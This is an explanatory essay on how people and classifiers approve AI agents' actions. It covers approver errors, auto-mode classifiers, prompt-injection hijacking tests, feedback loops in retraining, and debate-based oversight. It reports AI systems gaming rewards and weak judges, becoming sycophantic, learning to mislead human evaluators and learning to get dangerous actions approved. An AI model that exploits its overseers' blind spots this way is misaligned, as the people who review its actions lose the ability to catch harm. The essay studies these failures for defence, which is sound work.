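In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. In 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user responses than the ordinary setup and had the same 99% success rate. These results show that users would get a chance to reject harmful changes, but not whether they would notice them. Users may overlook harmful changes near the end of a long list of changed files, just as people overlook faults near the end of a long code review.

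### Rotating reviewers and asking for reasons

Rotating reviewers would give each person fewer prompts in a row. Anthropic's experiment did not test rotation, but it suggests the benefit might be modest, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Rotation also doesn't help with dangers that every reviewer overlooks, and a reviewer new to a project may not know which folders are safe to delete. But it can make errors easier to measure, because assigning requests to reviewers at random allows the comparisons of lenient and strict approvers described earlier.

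Another proposal is to ask people for a reason with each denial. A reason such as "I prefer to delete files myself" would help a developer distinguish a preference from a false denial. But if only denials require an explanation, approving becomes easier than denying, which could increase false approvals. A developer could avoid this by asking for reasons only after people have answered, and by also asking about a random sample of approvals. If a user denies 30 of 1,000 requests, asking about 15 denials and 15 approvals would take no more effort than asking about every denial.

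*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 129 students judged AI suggestions about their writing, and half had to give written reasons for every acceptance and rejection. The experiment doesn't settle how this requirement would affect permission prompts, because there people face many more decisions and a mistake can do immediate damage.

### When AI helps the reviewer

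An AI model could explain a command or recommend an answer, but people may then defer to the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias*, using difficult questions instead of permission requests.

Recchia and colleagues began with data from an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people were most often right when they had not consulted the model, and longer conversations went with more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects the model's mistakes. But harder questions also lead to longer conversations, so the data do not prove that people used it.

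In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions with help from an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's own score.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants said how confident they were in each of two answers, saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions from the same model.

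The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, and accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" the model's answer and concluded it must be correct.

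Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also think the suggestions were often too poor to lead participants to contradicting evidence, and that some participants may have followed them mechanically instead of judging the answer. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to guide a non-expert towards the right answer. But confidence in wrong answers rose about as much without the suggestions, so the suggestions don't explain the rise. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't separate confirmation bias from research that was misleading in itself. The participants were also mostly judging answers on subjects they didn't know, whereas a developer may be able to check a command directly.

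Still, the results are a reason to record an approver's answer before showing any AI recommendation. Otherwise, the approver may repeat the model's mistakes, and a developer who tested the model against those answers would count the mistakes as correct. The prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues reduce this risk by giving people facts about an action without saying whether to approve it.

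### Replacing approvals with written criteria

A more radical remedy is to stop asking people about most actions and have a model judge them against written criteria. The main argument for this is that a model can recognise dangerous commands better than people can. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions.

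Developers can also correct written criteria more directly than they can change users' habits. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack auto mode and recommend improvements. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether code would go to a public or private location. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated auto mode caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

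Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that models cannot replace human judgement. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and even a perfect model cannot recover information the user never gave. By contrast, a user's rule that lets the agent read only one folder leaves nothing to infer. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. None of the 21 commercial systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether actions were safe.

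The argument from industry practice has weakened since then, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August. The risk of attack remains. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. The test is weak evidence of how much the classifier helps, though, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode.

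Missing information is the strongest of these objections, but asking people to approve individual commands does not necessarily solve it. Users know best whether they want an old server deleted, but may not know that a script will delete it. An agent could ask the user about the server, and a model could check what the script does. Wang and colleagues also want models to help people this way, but would leave the final say to people.

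Written criteria can also move systematic errors from approvers to the model and to the people who write the criteria. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI agents that respond to permission requests on phones. When told to work through four steps and deny anything not strictly necessary, the agents granted almost no unnecessary permissions, but they also granted substantially fewer necessary ones. The same written rule can also produce different errors in different models. A shorter reminder to check whether the task needed the permission worked better for two of the models, but two others again refused more legitimate requests.

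If a classifier's developers overlook a danger, they can leave every user unprotected against it. When people approve actions, one person may catch what another misses, but a classifier tends to make the same mistake wherever the same situation arises. Its developers also decide which harms are serious enough to block, and a company that wants fewer interruptions may set that threshold too high.

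The change is worthwhile if the new errors do less harm than the old ones. Anthropic's experiment supports it for obviously dangerous commands, but it did not compare how often people and auto mode block safe ones. Developers can at least rerun a classifier on the same test requests without fatigue affecting the results. They still need audit labels from people who did not write the criteria, because those who did may have the same blind spots when they judge the results.

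Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that an ordinary permission prompt is a poor way to do this. A separate review that appears only for these changes and shows their effects might work better, but Anthropic did not test one in that experiment.

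## What happens when the requests change after deployment

An audit measures errors on the requests agents were making at the time. Suppose a developer deploys the policy trained on approver B, which allows every familiar command. If 1% of requests are familiar but dangerous, the policy lets through 100 dangerous commands in every 10,000 requests. If that share later rises to 10%, the same policy lets through 1,000.

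B's own approvals also become weaker evidence of safety. With the original mix, 1% of the familiar commands B allows are dangerous. If the mix changes to 1,000 dangerous and 8,100 safe familiar commands, 10% of those B allows are dangerous. In the earlier escalation example, where an expert review counted as a loss of 0.6 units, it was not worth reviewing the familiar commands B had allowed. With the new mix, it is worth reviewing all of them.

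### When automation changes what people see

Suppose a policy takes over all familiar requests and leaves B the 900 unfamiliar ones. B's error rate rises from 7% to 57% (515 of 900), even if B decides each request as before. The share of B's requests that are dangerous also rises, from 1.5% to 5.6%, so the prevalence effect may lead B to catch more of them. If that happens, the old audit no longer describes B's decisions on unfamiliar requests. The log also contains no new human decisions on familiar ones.

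If the log also includes the policy's decisions, retraining on it can reinforce the policy's mistakes. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that picks the most likely label labels them all "nurse". If people post its labels online and the next classifier learns from them, the bias grows. Similarly, suppose people allow 200 of 300 requests of some kind, and a policy that copies the majority decision allows the next 300. The log then contains 500 approvals in 600 requests, so the approval rate has risen from 67% to 83% without any new human decisions.

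Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this drift. Each round of retraining adds m new labels from people and k from the current model. Let δ be the most by which a trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. The model's bias then never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

((m + k) / m) × δ.

If δ is one percentage point and people supply half of the new labels, the limit is two points. If people supply 100 labels for every 2,000 from the model, the limit is 21 points. For a policy that copies the majority, δ can be so large that the limit guarantees nothing. In the example above, δ is at least 33 points, the gap between 67% and 100%. Even a tight limit only keeps the policy close to people's decisions, which include systematic errors.

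The proof also assumes that the requests stay the same. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) models applicants who adapt to the latest classifier. Their changes actually make them better qualified, but the classifier labels everyone it accepts as qualified, including some who are not. Each new classifier is therefore trained on a larger share of positive labels and accepts more people. With 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the classifier, the acceptance rate tended towards 100% on many datasets. The share of applicants who were truly qualified could meanwhile fall, because a lenient classifier gives them less reason to improve. An agent that adapts its requests to an approval policy could cause a similar drift, which would be more harmful if the changes only made the requests look safer.

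In both papers, labelling by probability helped. If the model gives an applicant a 67% chance of being qualified, it records "qualified" with probability 67% instead of every time. This stabilised Xie and Zhang's system but preserved the human labellers' bias. For approvals, it is simpler to mark the decisions that came from the policy and leave them out of the training data.

That is harder when the log records silence as agreement. *SURF* (2020) points out that, to a classifier that learns from users' corrections, a user who is too busy to correct anything looks the same as one who agrees. If 80% of users are too busy to correct a wrong decision, the record shows 80% agreement with it. Hedwig lets many actions go ahead with only a line in a summary, so a developer should not count silence about those lines as approval.

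Training on outcomes instead of approvals creates a different feedback loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that repeatedly retraining on such data can make a model perform worse even as the fitting method improves. Similarly, if a policy blocks every attempt to upload passwords, the log will contain no leaks, and a new policy trained only on recorded harm would not learn to block the uploads.

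Good results after deployment can be misleading too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use does harm. Agreement between a policy and its approvers is also misleading if the approvers see the policy's recommendation before deciding.

### When tools and tasks change

When B's team adopts a new tool, B may be suspicious of its commands for the first few weeks and then stop looking closely as they become familiar. An audit from the first month would measure B's false approval rate for these commands at 10%, although the rate later rises to 90%.

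The policy trained on B has the opposite problem, because it uses old records to classify commands as familiar. If the new tool replaces half of the 9,000 familiar safe commands, the policy will deny 4,500 more safe requests in every 10,000 until someone updates it.

Old decisions can also hide a recent change in what a user wants. A developer who approves 960 of the first 1,000 actions and then denies half of the next 100 still has an overall approval rate of 92%, which is above Hedwig's threshold for fewer check-ins. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight but have not tested this.

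Products change quickly as well. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but its published safety figures covered only Claude Code. People may ask those apps to do things that coding agents rarely do, such as sending personal messages. In the hijacking test that Anthropic commissioned, which used the versions available on 17 July, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against one of OpenAI's models in Codex with Auto-review. When Anthropic published the result three weeks later, OpenAI had already released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic said could change the results.

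A model's performance often declines as conditions change. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The review warns that this figure is not an estimate for any particular kind of tool.

### When agents learn what gets approved

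If a developer trains an agent to get its actions approved, the agent will tend to learn whatever the approver allows, including dangerous actions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a similar problem in language models trained on human feedback. Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of each response is multiplied by

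e^(s × reward),

and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The constant s measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

For approvals, we can treat the approval rate as the reward. Suppose an agent can complete a task with either a safe but unfamiliar command or a dangerous but familiar one, and at first chooses the dangerous one 5% of the time. Approver A allows the safe command 90% of the time and the dangerous one 10% of the time, while approver B allows the safe command 40% of the time and the dangerous one 90% of the time. The table shows how often the agent chooses the dangerous command after training.

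| Strength of training, s | Trained on A's approvals | Trained on B's approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 89% |

A's random errors only slow the agent's improvement, but B's systematic errors make the agent more dangerous. If a safe, familiar command could also do the job, B's approvals would favour it, because B allows 99% of such commands. Training on B's approvals is therefore most harmful when the safe way to do the job looks strange.

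A low average rate of false approvals doesn't rule out this problem. Shapira and colleagues show that weak training increases a behaviour if its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives, but strong training can increase it even if its average reward is lower. Suppose an approver has a 90% chance of allowing any given safe action. It always allows one of ten equally common kinds of dangerous action and never allows the other nine. Weak training makes dangerous actions rarer. But once the training strength s is above about 23, they are more common than before training, and nearly all are of the kind the approver always allows.

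*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that models trained on an imperfect reward became better at persuading human evaluators even when the models were wrong. People's mistaken approvals rose much less when the researchers rewarded only correct answers, so flaws in the reward seem to have caused much of the increase.

A related effect appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably helped make the model more sycophantic, though OpenAI had changed several other things too. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it a few days later.

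In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell as the judge became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Averaging eight votes by the same judge for each reward did not prevent this.

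*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that combining several reward models reduces this problem but does not remove it. Shapira and colleagues found that flawed rewards changed behaviour in every setup they tried. They derive a penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. A similar penalty for dangerous actions would require a way to recognise the actions that the approver failed to recognise.

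None of these experiments trained an agent on answers to permission prompts. They are good evidence that the effect exists, but they do not show how large it would be for approvals.

### Debate between AI systems

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic that argued against each answer before the judge decided. The critic gained whatever reward the other side lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. It also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

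The critic could exploit the judge's weaknesses too. In early trials without a word limit, it soon won almost every debate. Even critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because winning brought a higher reward. The results cover only maths, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that allows for systematic errors by its human judges. One AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. They break the claim into smaller questions, some of which people answer. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

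Bob may therefore choose a set of questions and, whenever the debate reaches one of them, replace the human answer with any other. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each kind comes up. If both sides play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice claims that a script is safe to run. If her whole argument depends on questions about network addresses, which make up 0.4% of all questions, Bob can overrule every answer and win. But if she has two separate arguments, either of which would be enough, and one depends on 0.8% of all questions and the other on a different 0.7%, Bob would have to overrule 1.5% to defeat both completely. That exceeds the 1% limit.

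Bob's set could be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it arises. Sampling ordinary questions would show whether the copy overrules too many of them. But the copy would have to plan much of its strategy in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

The fraction ε also depends on the set of questions it is measured over. Irving distinguishes the *natural distribution*, the questions people normally receive, from the *induced distribution*, the questions that trained debaters produce. Debaters might steer towards the questions that people get wrong. B, for example, errs on 7% of ordinary requests but on 90% of familiar dangerous ones. If a debate produced only familiar dangerous requests, the 7% figure would not be a useful measure of how reliable B's answers were. Developers can observe the induced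 distribution by running the debaters, but they may not know the natural one. Similarly, an agent trained on approvals may make requests that differ greatly from those in the original audit.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help to estimate ε if the distribution of questions is known. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this is not a great solution, since it sets ε by usefulness rather than safety. Using expert answers is more promising for approvals, since experts can audit them, though the experts may share the approvers' blind spots.

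Wei Dai raised another difficulty, which Irving's reply did not address. All the questions relevant to one narrow claim may make up less than ε of the total, so Bob could overrule every one of them and Alice would lose even if the claim were true. In the example above, this would happen if questions about the script made up only 0.5% of all questions.

### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. It argues that when agents are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

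Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes mistakes in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones remain. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but the share that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 18%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but a catch rate measured before training would greatly overestimate the share of mistakes they catch now.

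Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more of AI agents' mistakes than of people's. The mistakes may be unlike any that people make, some arguments may be too hard for people to follow, and reviewers may have to rush through a lot of work. Agents built from the same model may also share errors. Ten research papers might all seem to show that a new AI system is safe, but all be wrong because they rely on the same false assumption. Existing forms of debate lack a good way to combine evidence when its errors may be linked in hidden ways.

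Their paper presents an argument, not experimental results, and they accept that many of today's agents' errors are fairly easy to catch. The argument is also weaker for permission requests than for alignment research, because a developer can run many commands safely in a copy of the system, whereas nobody can safely test whether a very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe. The concentration of mistakes is still a concern for any agent trained using approvals.

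### A monitoring routine

A developer can detect many of these changes by repeating parts of the original audit. The intervals and thresholds below are starting points for a busy system, and nobody has tested them together.

| What to measure | How often | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests of each kind | Daily, from the log | A share doubles, or a new kind of command appears |
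| Wrong decisions in a random sample of 100 requests, including those that no person saw | Weekly | The sample contains at least five false approvals |
| Approvers' error rates on planted test prompts | Every three months, and after any change to the prompts | A rate moves outside the previous confidence interval |
| The policy's errors on a private test set | Before any new version of the agent or policy goes live | The new version does worse on any kind of request |
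| Share of training labels that came from people | Before each retraining | The policy's own decisions appear as human labels |

In the example at the start of this section, a weekly sample of 100 requests would contain an average of one familiar dangerous command before the tenfold rise and ten after it. The threshold of five would have a 98% chance of catching the rise in the first week, and would raise a false alarm about once in six years.

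Random samples are much less useful for rarer dangers. If password uploads rose from one request in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 90% of the time. The developer would need to sample risky requests more heavily or run them in isolation. If the agent learns from approvals, the developer should also repeat the audit after each round of training, using the new agent's requests.

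The right response depends on what has changed:

- **Only the mix of requests.** The error rates for each kind still hold, so the developer can recalculate which requests to escalate without retraining.
- **The approvers' error rates.** The developer should update the correction applied to their labels and then retrain the policy.
- **The tools or tasks.** The developer should collect audit labels for the new kinds of request before retraining, and escalate those requests in the meantime.
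- **The agent's behaviour, because it has learned to exploit approvals.** Retraining the policy on more approvals would repeat the error. The developer should change the agent's reward and use audit labels to retrain the policy.

*High Time for Pathology AI* similarly recommends retraining medical tools only after finding the cause of a problem. It also advises setting thresholds for warnings and suspension in advance and planning how to restore the previous version. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to dismiss a warning because other results look good, as OpenAI did when its expert testers raised concerns. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over such concerns even when user tests look good.

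A serious false approval needs a response even before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but it had already reduced much of the harm by changing the model's instructions. The quickest safeguard for an approval policy is to stop automatically approving the affected kind of request. Hedwig lets developers withdraw trust from one area of the code without erasing what it has learned about the rest.
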